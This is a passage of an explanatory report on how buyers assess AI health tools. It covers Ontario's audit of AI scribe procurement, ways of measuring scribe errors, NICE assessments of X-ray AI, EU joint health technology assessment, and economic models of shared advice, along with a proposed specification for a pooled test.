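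A test that looks large can also be too small to cover many groups. The same Ontario audit examined a facial recognition service that will let people prove their identity online. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a group it called "too small" and not diverse enough in its own report. Split evenly among ten groups by age, sex and skin colour, 214 people would make about 21 per group, and finding no errors among 21 people is compatible with an error rate of about 13%.

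Deliberately hard cases have the opposite drawback. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a stress test in which clinicians rated the notes lower than in earlier studies of everyday use. Hard cases help tell vendors apart, but an assessor should not present the result as the error rate a clinic can expect.

Ontario's test method could also have hidden errors, because a scribe may produce a different note each time it processes the same recording. A product that makes a serious error in 40% of its attempts has a 36% chance of getting both recordings right the first time. If the vendor runs each recording five times and submits the best note, the chance rises to 98%. The Auditor General of Ontario raised this risk but did not find that any vendor had done it. If any did, their scribes are worse than the results suggest.

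### What counts as an error

Two teams can score the same notes and get very different error rates. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked notes from 100 consultations for invented content. With strict, literal instructions, it found a rate of 35.2%. It flagged, for example, a note that said "postprandial pain" when the patient had said "pain after I eat", and notes that used a drug's generic name instead of its brand name. When the instructions allowed medical paraphrase and synonyms, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. A vendor that advertises a 9% rate may therefore be no better than one that reports 35%.

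A pooled assessor could use AI judges to save clinicians from reading hundreds of notes, but the judges are poor at detecting what is missing, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A judge can check each statement in a note against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. MEDEC, a set of test notes that researchers use to rate such judges, includes wrong statements but no omissions, so a judge can do well on it and still miss omissions, the fault that 17 of Ontario's 20 scribes had. Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. One common method, when told to flag every suspected gap, flagged 98.7% of notes that had nothing wrong with them. An assessor that uses an AI judge should report omissions separately and publish the judge's false-alarm rate.

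Judging a scribe's error rate requires knowing how often doctors make the same errors. *One note in three* (2026), which tested three scribes on identical consultations, acknowledges that it had no human notes for comparison. It cites a vendor's evaluation in which reviewers flagged 31% of scribes' notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some of that 20% probably reflects reviewers being too strict, but they were presumably just as strict with the scribes' notes, so the 11-point gap is more informative than either figure alone. Ontario's evaluators had no physicians' notes to compare with the scribes' notes.

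### What the agency, the minister and doctors replied

Supply Ontario answered each recommendation in the audit report.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Give security, privacy, accuracy and bias more weight | Disagrees |
| Set minimum thresholds for them | Agrees for future AI purchases, and mentions security and privacy but not accuracy or bias |
| Adopt good practice from other places | Agrees, and will review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner |
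| Make scribe users confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agrees, and will look into whether this is feasible in future purchases |
| Collect outside security reports every year and check what they cover | Agrees; current scribe contracts include a yearly SOC 2 Type II report |
| Demand bias test results or run bias tests | Agrees, and will ask vendors for results in future purchases |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, and will "consider" them |

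Only the yearly security reports affect scribes that doctors already use. Spence's office checks on its recommendations after two years and again after five. The current list expires in April 2028, shortly before the first check is due, unless Supply Ontario uses its option to extend it by a year.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public procurement, told reporters that the errors occurred while the province was still reviewing the scribes, which was "not actually in operational use with doctors". Spence replied that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. Crawford is right that the notes came from simulated recordings and harmed no patient. But a test before purchase is meant to predict how a product will behave afterwards, and the products that made these errors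 went on the list.

Other critics said that the results were out of date. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, called it "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He said the industry had known this for years and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The models behind scribes have improved a great deal since then. However, when Supply Ontario reopened the list in January 2026, it barred existing vendors from applying, according to Supply Ontario (2026), so the original 20 were not retested. An easy way to measure their improvement would be to run the two old recordings through the current versions. This would produce 40 notes, which one clinician could score in a working day at ten minutes each.

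Falk also warned that attacks on the programme could push doctors towards unmanaged consumer tools. The audit report describes a case from September 2024, when an unapproved transcription tool that a former Ontario hospital employee had used recorded a discussion of patients at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. That is a good reason to have an approved list and to make it reliable enough that doctors want to use it.

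The main defence, though, is that doctors check every note. The physicians interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) take this seriously. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, always reviews and revises his notes. He has corrected one that had Iraq instead of Iran, and another that recorded a patient's two alcoholic drinks a week as none. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, repeats important details aloud in case the scribe missed them the first time. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, has heard of colleagues who spell out drug names, and compares reviewing a scribe's note to reviewing a medical student's.

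But these are a few doctors who agreed to be interviewed, and they are probably more careful than average. OntarioMD tells doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that they did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so, so nobody knows how many notes go into patients' files unread. Crawford said that practitioners always review the notes. That is their professional duty, and neglecting it may have legal consequences, but he gave no figures on how often they fulfil it.

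The share of errors that doctors catch matters a great deal at this scale. Suppose 10% of draft notes contain a serious error. If doctors catch 80% of those errors, 2% of the final notes still contain one, and if they catch half, 5% do. A programme that handles 1.2 million consultations a month would produce 24,000 faulty notes in the first case and 60,000 in the second.

Doctors will also find omissions harder to catch than wrong words. Haque could see the word "Iraq" on the screen and know that it was wrong, but nothing on the screen shows that the scribe left a sentence out. A doctor may remember that the patient mentioned panic attacks when reviewing the note straight after the visit, but not when reviewing thirty notes in the evening. Omissions also occur in real use. Humber River Health (2025), a Toronto hospital network, recorded 2,159 consultations with a scribe and reported overly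 summarised notes in mental health and a high editing burden overall. That burden gives busy doctors a reason to skip the review.

A compulsory sign-off would help, though a doctor can tick a box without reading the note. Scribe software could also log how long a note stayed open before the doctor signed it and how many words changed. Reading a 600-word note takes more than two minutes at normal speed, so one signed after five seconds went into the record unread. If every practice on a shared list sent these figures to the assessor, without patient details, the assessor could report how often doctors review their notes.

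### Canada Health Infoway's programme

A national programme that came after Ontario's was more careful. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, drew up a list of nine scribe vendors and offered primary care clinicians a free licence for a year. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which Spence and an Infoway executive spoke, a national advisory group set the clinical, business, privacy and security requirements, helped test the vendors' products and watched live demonstrations. Infoway drew on Ontario's work and wanted to spare each province from repeating the evaluation.

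A live demonstration solves one of Ontario's problems, because a vendor cannot run a recording five times and pick the best note while evaluators are watching. But the sample is still small if evaluators see only one or two consultations. Canada Health Infoway's *AI Scribe Program* lists the criteria as vendor capabilities, privacy, cybersecurity, integration with record systems and clinical usability. Accuracy is not a separate criterion, though it may come under usability.

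Eight of Infoway's nine vendors are also on Ontario's list, which has grown from 20 vendors to 29. Infoway's process may have picked the better products, but any of the eight that were among the original 20 made at least one error in Ontario's test.

Infoway clearly did better at measuring what happened afterwards. Canada Health Infoway (2026) published an independent evaluation covering 12,019 clinicians between June 2025 and February 2026. Nearly 70% of those who answered the surveys said that their administrative burden had fallen, and almost 80% reported a lower cognitive load. After six months they reported saving an average of 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly an hour outside them. These savings are useful, but far below the five to seven hours a week that Crawford claimed for Ontario's doctors. The share of notes that clinicians finished on the same day rose from 55.9%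 to nearly 75%.

The evaluation gives good evidence that scribes save time, but much weaker evidence that the nine approved products are accurate. A review of patient charts in some Ontario practices found that the completeness of notes rose from 92.9% to 95.5%. This is some reassurance about omissions, at least once a doctor has edited the note. But a complete note can still contain a blood test that nobody ordered, and Infoway's announcement gives no figure for invented content or wrong drugs. Clinicians also chose to join the programme, and those who disliked their scribe may have been less likely to answer a survey six months later.

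### A specification for a shared test

A buyers' group could put the following terms into its agreement with the assessor. The numbers are suggestions, and the group should adjust them based on how much harm an error could do.

| Part of the test | Ontario's procurement | A sounder version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of consultations | 2 | 300, in ten groups of 30 |
| Choice of consultations | The same two simulated recordings for every vendor | The same set for every vendor, from a bank that vendors never see, with groups for strong accents, interpreters, children, several speakers, mental health and long lists of drugs |
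| Who runs the scribe | The vendor, offline | The assessor, on the version for sale, counting the first note it produces |
| Scoring | Clinicians' judgement, worth 20 of 530 points | Two clinicians who do not know the vendor, with a written list of the facts each note must contain and separate counts of invented, wrong and missing content |
| Baseline | None | Notes that doctors wrote from the same recordings, mixed in with the rest |
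| Pass rule | Total score only | A minimum threshold for each kind of serious error, for security evidence and for bias, and then a total score |
| Later tests | New vendors only when the list reopened | Every vendor, once a year and after any change of model, with some new recordings |

If 20 vendors each processed all 300 recordings, and two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every note, the scoring would take 2,000 hours. The assessor can more than halve that by testing in two rounds. In the first, every scribe processes 30 recordings and drops out if it makes a serious error in three or more. A scribe that errs in 30% of consultations would almost never pass this round, and one that errs in 2% would pass about 98% of the time. About four in ten of those that err in 10% of consultations would also pass, so the remaining scribes process the other 270 recordings. If the limit for the whole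 test is 15 serious errors in 300 recordings, a scribe with a 10% error rate has almost no chance of passing the whole test, while one with a 2% rate is almost certain to.

If eight vendors reach the second round, the scoring takes 920 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $138,000, or less than $12 for each clinician in Infoway's programme. The assessor would also have to pay for the recordings, but it could reuse most of them the next year as long as they stay secret.

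Thirty recordings per group are enough to find a serious weakness but not to rule one out, since a scribe that makes no errors in them could still have a true error rate of about 10% in that group. The assessor should therefore publish the count for each group next to the overall result. A scribe that makes 8 errors in 300 notes passes comfortably, but if 6 of them fall among the 30 consultations with an interpreter, the assessor should approve it for everything except interpreted consultations. A clinic that sees many refugees can then choose another product, and a practice that never uses interpreters can buy this one after its own silent run.

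## Using health technology assessment

An AI tool can be accurate without helping patients, or cost more than it is worth. Health technology assessment (HTA) assesses both benefit and value for money for a whole health service. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this. Hospitals and clinicians make the final decision, but NICE expects them to take its guidance fully into account.

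### How an assessment works

1. **Scope.** The HTA body writes down which patients the tool is for, who will use it and what it will be compared with. The comparator is normally what happens now. For software that looks for fractures, NICE chose a nurse or doctor in urgent care reading the X-ray without help. A comparison with consultant radiologists would have made the same software look less useful.

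2. **Evidence review.** An outside team searches for studies and judges how well each one matches the scope. A good study of the wrong patients counts for little.

3. **Economic model.** The team estimates what the tool would cost the health service and how much health it would add.

4. **Committee judgement.** A standing committee, joined by specialists in the condition and a lay member, weighs the review and the model. It also hears from clinical and patient experts, who often know where a model departs from real practice.

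5. **Recommendation.** NICE has a quicker process, called early value assessment, for promising products with thin evidence. It can let hospitals use a product while the company gathers more evidence, or restrict it to research.

Models usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at half that quality of life counts as 0.5. The cost per QALY is the extra cost of the tool divided by the extra QALYs it brings.

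Suppose a hospital X-rays 10,000 people a year for suspected fractures, and 2,000 of them have one. Staff find 1,800 of these without help and 1,880 with software that costs £1 per scan. Each of the 80 extra patients avoids three weeks of pain that would have lowered their quality of life by 0.2. That is worth 0.2 × 3/52, or about 0.0115 QALYs each and 0.92 in total. The software costs £10,000. It saves £12,000 because 80 people avoid a £150 return visit, but it adds £16,000 by sending 80 people without a fracture to a clinic at £200 each. The net cost is £14,000, or about £15,200 per QALY.

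NICE's model for fracture software used a limit of £20,000 per QALY, so this tool would pass. If its specificity were one percentage point lower, it would send 160 healthy people to the clinic instead of 80, the cost would rise to £32,500 per QALY, and the tool would fail.

Some analysts report *net health benefit*, which is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the same money could have bought elsewhere. In the first case this is 0.92 − 14,000/20,000 = 0.22, and in the second it is −0.58.

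### Chest X-rays: research only

In September 2023 NICE published its decision on software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. NICE considered the software's use for adults sent for an X-ray by their GP, compared with a radiologist or reporting radiographer working alone. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), the review covered 14 products and found no evidence for 10 of them.

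The evidence for the other four was weak. Six studies compared specialists using the software with specialists working alone, but none made clear where the patients came from. Five more compared the software alone with a specialist alone, although the NHS would not use the software on its own, and only one covered patients referred by GPs. All 11 used old X-rays. Some left out poor images or very small nodules, the cases where a reader most needs help.

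The source of the patients matters because most people whose GP orders a chest X-ray do not have cancer, while hospital patients are more often ill and have more advanced disease that is easier to see. The committee concluded that the accuracy figures probably would not apply to patients referred by GPs. The committee also had no data on how often the software rejected an image, and no study had found that the software made reading faster. Too many false alarms would send healthy people for CT scans and lengthen the queue for everyone else.

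NICE therefore restricted the software to research. Hospitals that already used it could continue if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed each image. NICE's consultation draft was blunter. It said the software "cannot be used for early routine use", whereas the final version opens with a call for more research.

In February 2025 NICE removed one product, Red dot, because it was no longer on sale in the UK. The only two studies that measured accuracy at finding lung cancer itself, rather than nodules, both tested Red dot, so there were none for the 13 remaining products.

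### The trial that followed

NICE had named LungIMPACT, a trial then in progress, as a possible source of better evidence. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They ran qXR, which tuberculosis programmes also use, on 93,326 X-rays at five NHS hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, X-rays that qXR flagged as abnormal went to radiologists for immediate reporting. On other days, they waited their usual turn. Radiologists could see the software's marks every day.

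With prioritisation, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result for diagnoses is less certain than the result for scans, because with 558 cancers the data are compatible with anything from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one.

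Nick Woznitza, who led the trial for the London hospital trust UCLH, said that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting" (UCLH, 2026). Patients still had to wait for a scan, a clinic slot and a meeting of specialists. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. When radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the study included only 49 cancers.

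The software may still be useful in other ways. It disagreed with the radiologist's report on 30% of X-rays. Expert reviewers checked 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's figure of 6,750 seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray and the radiologist had reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 when both had flagged the X-ray. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if the radiologist had followed the software, but their cancers may also have been harder to see, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear reporting errors.

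Every patient's X-ray went through the software, so the trial cannot show whether hospitals should use it at all. It does answer one of NICE's questions about faster diagnosis, but only for one way of using one product. In June 2026, three months after publication, the recommendations on NICE's guidance page had not changed.

### Fractures: allowed while evidence is gathered

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (January 2025) allows hospitals to use four products for two years while the companies collect evidence. It restricts a fifth, qMSK, to research because nobody had compared staff reading X-rays with and without it.

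The review found 16 studies. Eight evaluated only BoneView and five evaluated only RBfracture. Across all of them, staff typically found more fractures with the software and did not raise more false alarms.

| Product | Who read the X-rays | Fractures found without it | Fractures found with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
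| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

These gains are probably overstated. None of the studies took place in UK urgent care, and most readers saw the X-ray without the patient or the notes. Clinical experts told the committee that staff do better in practice than in the studies. NICE cites an estimate that missed or delayed diagnosis occurs in 3–10% of cases. If staff miss 10% of fractures, no software can raise the share they find by more than 10 points, so BoneView's 13-point gain could not be repeated. Some studies also used the software's output to help decide which patients had a fracture, which biases the results in its favour.

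The economic model had gaps as well. Some companies gave no price, so the team assumed £1 per scan. The team also understated the software's benefit by assuming that a missed fracture causes only pain until the patient returns, when a two-week delay can mean a different operation. Three products had a positive net health benefit, but in most cases the margin of error included zero, so the model could not rule out that the software does more harm than good for the money. Only changes in accuracy made much difference to the result, even though experts' estimates of set-up costs ranged from £1,200 to £120,000 per centre.

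The evidence on fractures was better than the evidence on chest X-rays, but still not good. NICE could accept it because mistakes about fractures matter less. Staff in urgent care still make the decision, and a radiologist or reporting radiographer usually checks the X-ray later, so someone should catch a missed fracture within days or weeks. A GP patient's chest X-ray does not routinely get a second reading. Two companies, Gleamer and Milvue, had products in both assessments and got permission for their fracture tools but not their chest tools. NICE's verdict applies to a particular use of a tool, so buyers should not take it as a judgement on the vendor.

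To keep the permission, each company must confirm every year that it is gathering the evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it is not. The two years end in January 2027, and NICE's recommendations stand unchanged until then.

### Where AI strains the method

HTA was developed around medicines, which stay the same after they are assessed, whereas software changes. When the model showed that Rayvolve was not cost-effective, its maker, AZmed, objected that the underlying study had tested an outdated version of the algorithm. The committee looked at another study, found better results and accepted the product. That may have been right, but any vendor with a poor result can make the same objection, and nobody makes it against a favourable study of an old version. Woznitza and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing qXR for the whole trial. However, the result was published 32 months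 after the first patient's X-ray, so hospitals now have excellent evidence about a version from 2023. NICE could reduce these problems by printing the version number beside each recommendation and stating which kinds of update would reopen it.

The benefit also depends on who uses the software and how they use it. In the table above, radiologists gained 3 points and emergency physicians 13, so a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray before the patient leaves would gain much less than a small unit without one. Staff may also come to rely on the software and look less carefully for problems it does not cover. NICE suggests that staff read the X-ray before looking at the software's answer. This protects their judgement but leaves little chance to save time, so a hospital can't count on both benefits in its business case.

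A third difficulty is that NICE often assesses products as a group, but a hospital buys one of them. The four fracture tools share a recommendation, although BoneView had nine studies behind it and TechCare Alert had two, both of which tested only radiologists. NICE thinks the tools probably perform differently and asks for studies that compare them directly. On chest X-rays, NICE gave the same recommendation for a product with no evidence as for one with some weak evidence. Buyers can find these differences in the committee's discussion, but not in the list of product names at the top.

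This is partly because NICE reviews studies and does not run the tools. If a company never commissions a study, the committee has nothing to judge. During the chest X-ray assessment, clinical experts pointed out that junior doctors must reach a minimum standard before they may report X-rays, but that software had no such benchmark. A shared test on secret images would have provided one for all 14 products, including the 10 that had no evidence.

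### Whether hospitals followed the verdict

In June 2023, three months before NICE restricted chest X-ray software to research, the government announced £21 million to put chest AI into hospitals. The AI Diagnostic Fund paid for tools in 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. Those trusts bought the tools through 12 regional imaging networks, each of which chose a tool for all its trusts.

The purchases went ahead despite NICE's verdict, which did not strictly rule them out. The verdict covered only GP referrals, while some networks bought tools for CT scans or emergency patients, and it allowed money from outside core NHS budgets. According to NICE's page on the guidance, evaluations of the Fund are meant to fill the gaps in the evidence. The hospitals also met one of NICE's main conditions, that software should work alongside a clinician, because staff had to finish their own reading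 before they looked at the software's.

Buying together was slow. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. The networks were supposed to sign contracts by November 2023, but the three studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Hospitals were due to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 of the 66 trusts had done so by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

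Staff on the selection panels had little time, and some doubted that they knew enough about AI to distinguish between the bids. Vendors sent so many technical documents that panel members worried about missing something important. Losing vendors complained, and some brought legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts for their member trusts, so some chose a lead trust to do it and others left each trust to sign its own.

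Much of the remaining work was not pooled, and perhaps could not have been. Trusts stored images on different systems, so engineers often had to connect the same tool separately at each trust. Trusts also had their own safety and data protection forms and were often unwilling or unable to accept forms completed by another. One network avoided the repeated connection work because it had already given all its trusts the same IT systems. Dedicated project managers also helped, while trusts without one gave the job to clinical staff on top of their usual work.

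The networks could have shared more of the work of choosing vendors. Sixteen vendors bid, and each of the ten networks received 6.6 bids on average, so together they scored about 66 bids and ended up with two vendors. One national panel could have examined each vendor once, with about a quarter of the work, and left the networks to decide which kind of tool they needed. The networks had different needs, but panel members noticed that vendors had hardly adapted their bids to local circumstances.

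The Fund has so far been a disappointing source of evidence. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, could not study the tools in everyday use because hospitals had started so late, and left their effects on care and costs to a second phase. Trusts had to submit baseline figures before they got their money, but many struggled because the data were in separate systems.

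The UK government went ahead with a national rollout in June 2026, when its announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promised £20 million to bring AI X-ray tools to every trust by 2029 and called them "proven technology". The announcement does not mention NICE's verdict or the LungIMPACT trial. Its main figure is that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 "for the most complex cases previously", which may not be a like-for-like comparison. The figure also measures reading speed, and reading was the only step that LungIMPACT found to be faster, with no benefit at later steps. A small hospital that gets one of these tools can't take the national rollout as a sign that NICE has approved it.

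### Joint assessments in the European Union

The EU is trying to pool HTA between countries. Under a 2021 regulation, national HTA bodies jointly review the clinical evidence on how well a product works and how safe it is compared with existing treatment, and how certain those findings are. They are not allowed to judge in the joint report whether the product is worth having. Each country decides that itself, along with the price and whether its health service will pay for it.

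Pooling is difficult from the first step, setting a shared scope, because countries treat the same disease differently and the scope has to reflect all their needs. If they name four comparators between them and want results for three groups of patients, the company has to supply 12 analyses where one country might have asked for two.

Joint assessments started in January 2025 with cancer medicines and advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and will cover all new medicines from 2030. The European Commission scheduled the first medical devices for 2026. The regulation lists the use of AI as one reason to select a device, but the device is eligible only if an EU expert panel has already given an opinion on its clinical evidence. For devices other than laboratory tests, these opinions cover high-risk implants and certain devices that deliver or remove medicines. Software that reads X-rays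 would not normally qualify, and an AI scribe certainly would not. For now, small hospitals in the EU cannot expect a joint assessment of the AI tools they are most likely to buy.

The EU turned to legislation after a voluntary system fell short. From 2010 to 2021, national bodies produced joint assessments through a network called EUnetHTA, but agencies were free to ignore them. When the Commission proposed the law in 2018, it listed the low national uptake of this joint work, and the resulting duplication, among the problems to solve. Countries must now give the joint report due consideration, attach it to their own assessment and explain how they used it. They may not ask the company for the same data twice, but they may still add their own clinical analyses, so the law does less to prevent duplicate review than duplicate paperwork. England's hospital trusts had the same problem within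 a single health service, where they would not accept one another's safety forms.

### HTA as a pooled assessment

The great strength of HTA is that outsiders can see the reasoning and argue with it. For the fracture decision, NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures in on X-rays* (2024) made the full set of committee papers public, including the outside team's report, comments from interested parties and the team's replies. The report lists what changed after an earlier version went out for comment. A doctor who disagrees with the verdict can find the assumption that produced it. By contrast, buyers using Ontario's scribe list learned about the accuracy scores only because an auditor looked for them.

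Open argument favours companies, which have more time and money for it than small clinics do. AZmed had a strong incentive to dispute a poor result. A two-doctor practice is unlikely to read a committee file and object that a favourable figure is too high, so the committee's own clinical experts have to raise such objections, as they did with the fracture studies.

HTA is also slow, mostly because the evidence takes a long time to produce. NICE published its decision on fracture software four months after the committee met in September 2024, but its chest X-ray decision has stood for more than three years. In that time hospitals bought the tools, and the LungIMPACT trial, already under way when NICE decided, was completed and its result published.

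Limited coverage is the most serious weakness. NICE's plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, counts 17 published evaluations of AI medical devices since 2023 and commits NICE to four more that year. In December 2026, a committee's draft guidance recommended five AI tools for detecting prostate cancer (Healthcare Today, *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer*, 2026). *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, an article about a British radiology department, notes that the US regulator had cleared more than 1,200 AI devices by April 2026, nearly 80% of them for radiology. The American and British markets differ, and one NICE evaluation can cover a dozen products, but 17 evaluations of that size would cover only about 200.

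NICE wants to halve the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030, partly by using AI itself. It is also working with the medicines and devices regulator on how to evaluate products that keep changing. Faster reviews would help with coverage, but not for products that nobody has studied.

A small hospital can learn a lot from an HTA report in an hour if it reads past the recommendation. It should check that the report names its product and its kind of patient, then read the list of evidence gaps, which shows what experts with far more time could not establish. For fracture software, the gaps include how often the software fails to process an image and whether staff using it miss other conditions on the same X-ray. The hospital can count processing failures itself from the first day of use. It should also check when the recommendation might change. NICE advises centres negotiating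 contracts to consider that its fracture recommendations may change after two years. A hospital that signed a three-year contract in 2026 without a break clause could be paying until 2029 for a tool that NICE stops recommending in 2027.

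## How a shared verdict changes buyers' own checking

Many buyers will read only an assessor's recommendation, sometimes with good reason. Once an assessor has approved a tool, a small buyer often has no reason to run its own check, because the check would be too weak to change the decision.

Suppose that 75% of the tools vendors offer are sound, so a buyer who always trusts the vendor is right 75% of the time. An assessor also judges 75% of tools correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the vendors'. Out of 1,600 tools, the assessor would approve 1,000 and refuse 600.

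| Assessor's verdict | Sound tools | Unsound tools | Chance that a tool is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Refused | 300 | 300 | 50% |

When vendor and assessor agree, the tool is sound with 90% probability. Suppose a clinic can run its own check, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Of 1,000 approved tools, 900 would be sound and 100 unsound. The check would fail 270 of the sound tools and 70 of the unsound ones, so an approved tool that fails still has a 79% chance (270 of 340) of being sound, and the clinic should buy it. The clinic would therefore buy the tool whatever the check showed, and if the check takes 14 hours, like the minimum local check described earlier, those hours are wasted.

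A tool that the shared assessment has refused is equally likely to be sound or unsound, so the buyer's decision depends on their own check. Among refused tools, 70% of those that pass the check are sound, and 70% of those that fail are unsound.

This assessor improves buyers' decisions only through these checks. A buyer who always believes the vendor makes the correct decision 75% of the time. If the buyer also consults the assessor and tosses a coin whenever the assessor and vendor disagree, the figure is still 75%: 56.25% from the cases where both are right, plus half of the 37.5% where they disagree. If the buyer runs the check in those cases instead, the total rises to 82.5%.

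A more accurate assessor would end local checking. If it judged 90% of tools correctly, a refused tool that passed the clinic's check would still be sound only 44% of the time, so the clinic should follow the verdict whatever the result of its own check. The clinic would then decide correctly 90% of the time without checking. A fall in local checking is therefore not in itself a sign of harm.

In these figures, buying an unsound tool counts as no worse than passing up a sound one, which may be reasonable for software that books meeting rooms but not for software that suggests drug doses. Suppose an unsound tool does five times as much harm as a sound one does good. Buying all 1,000 approved tools then yields 900 − 5 × 100 = 400 units of benefit, while buying only those that pass the local check yields 630 − 5 × 30 = 480. The check gives the better result when an unsound tool does more than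 270/70, or about 3.9, times as much harm as a sound one does good.

The figures also depend on the assessor being independent. If it only repeats what the vendor told it, its approval leaves the chance that a tool is sound at 75%, and a buyer's own check becomes worthwhile once the harm is only 1.3 times the benefit. Buyers who rely on a self-certified registry are in this position.

### Two models of shared advice

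Economists have studied the same problem among shareholders. A large investment fund may have to vote at thousands of company meetings a year, on matters such as executives' pay and the election of directors. Many funds hire a *proxy adviser*, a firm that researches the proposals and advises all its clients how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the market.

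*Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) found that a proxy adviser leads to better-informed votes only if its information is precise enough. In the model, the adviser sets a fee, and each shareholder then decides whether to buy the advice, pay for its own research, do both or do neither. Then they vote, and the majority decides.

A shareholder's vote makes a difference only if the others are tied, so each shareholder compares its own research with the adviser's recommendation on accuracy for the price. It does not consider that its research would add new information to the vote, while following the adviser would only repeat the same advice. Mistakes in shareholders' separate research tend to cancel out when they vote, but those who follow the adviser all make the same mistake. As more shareholders choose the advice, the group can end up knowing less, even if the adviser is better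 informed than any one member and has no conflict of interest.

An earlier draft, Malenko and Malenko (2016), gives an example with 35 shareholders, whose own research would be right 65% of the time. Without an adviser, each shareholder does the research with a probability of 44.5% and otherwise votes at random, yet the majority is still right about 79% of the time. With an adviser that is right 75% of the time, all the shareholders stop doing research, and the majority is right less often than without an adviser. The adviser improves the vote only if it is right more than 92% of the time.

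The required accuracy is so high partly because of the price. An adviser that accurate makes the most profit by charging a high fee, which only about 17% of the shareholders pay, and the rest vote at random. If the advice were almost free, everyone would follow it, and its accuracy would only have to exceed 79%. A buyers' group avoids this part of the problem if it pays an AI assessor a flat fee and sends the verdicts to every member.

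In *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026) reach a more favourable result with a different model, in which the company's board recommends how to vote and is at least as well informed as any single shareholder. (Wagner chaired a non-profit proxy adviser until 2019, as the paper discloses.) Without an adviser, shareholders therefore approve whatever the board proposes and do no research. An adviser who agrees with the board changes nothing. But if the adviser opposes the board, shareholders no longer know whom to believe, so investigating becomes worthwhile.

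In their example, the board is right 75% of the time, the adviser 70% and a shareholder's own research 60%. If shareholders follow the board, 75% of decisions are correct, however many shareholders there are. Adding the adviser raises this to 78.4% with three shareholders, 85.5% with 21 and 91.7% with 101. It cannot exceed 92.5%, because in the other 7.5% of cases the board and the adviser are both wrong and no shareholder does any research.

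The result depends on the advice arriving before shareholders decide whether to do research. Later advice can't prompt research, brings no improvement when the board is well informed, and may reduce research when the board is not. The result also requires the adviser to be roughly as good as the board, because if one source is much better than the other, shareholders follow it even when the two disagree.

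The two results differ mostly because of different assumptions about what shareholders would do without the adviser. Malenko and Malenko assume shareholders would do some research, which the adviser can displace, while Buechel and colleagues assume they would do none. A two-doctor practice that would otherwise rely on the vendor's brochure is closer to the second case. But some independent hospitals evaluate most of their models, and a shared verdict could displace part of that work.

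### Where the comparison with AI buyers fails

A vote combines what all the shareholders know, but AI buyers decide separately. If 21 clinics each test the same AI scribe and decide whether to buy it, none of them learns anything from the other 20. The loss in Malenko and Malenko's model occurs only because the decision is collective. They point out that a company with a single shareholder would always gain from an adviser with useful information. A clinic that reasons correctly is in the same position, and loses nothing by dropping a check that could not have changed its decision.

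This changes if the clinics report what they find. Suppose 21 clinics each run the check that is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 97% of the time, compared with 90% when the vendor and the assessor agree. The assessor would need far fewer reports to change its verdict. One failed check lowers the chance that an approved tool is sound from 90% to 79%, a second to 62% and a third to 41%. The assessor in this example should withdraw its approval once failed checks outnumber passes by three.

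Real checks would overlap more than this. Ten clinics with the same kind of patients may all miss the same weakness, and a tool that suits one clinic may not suit another, so the clinics would not all be answering the same question. The 97% figure is therefore an upper limit, but the reports can be useful without being independent.

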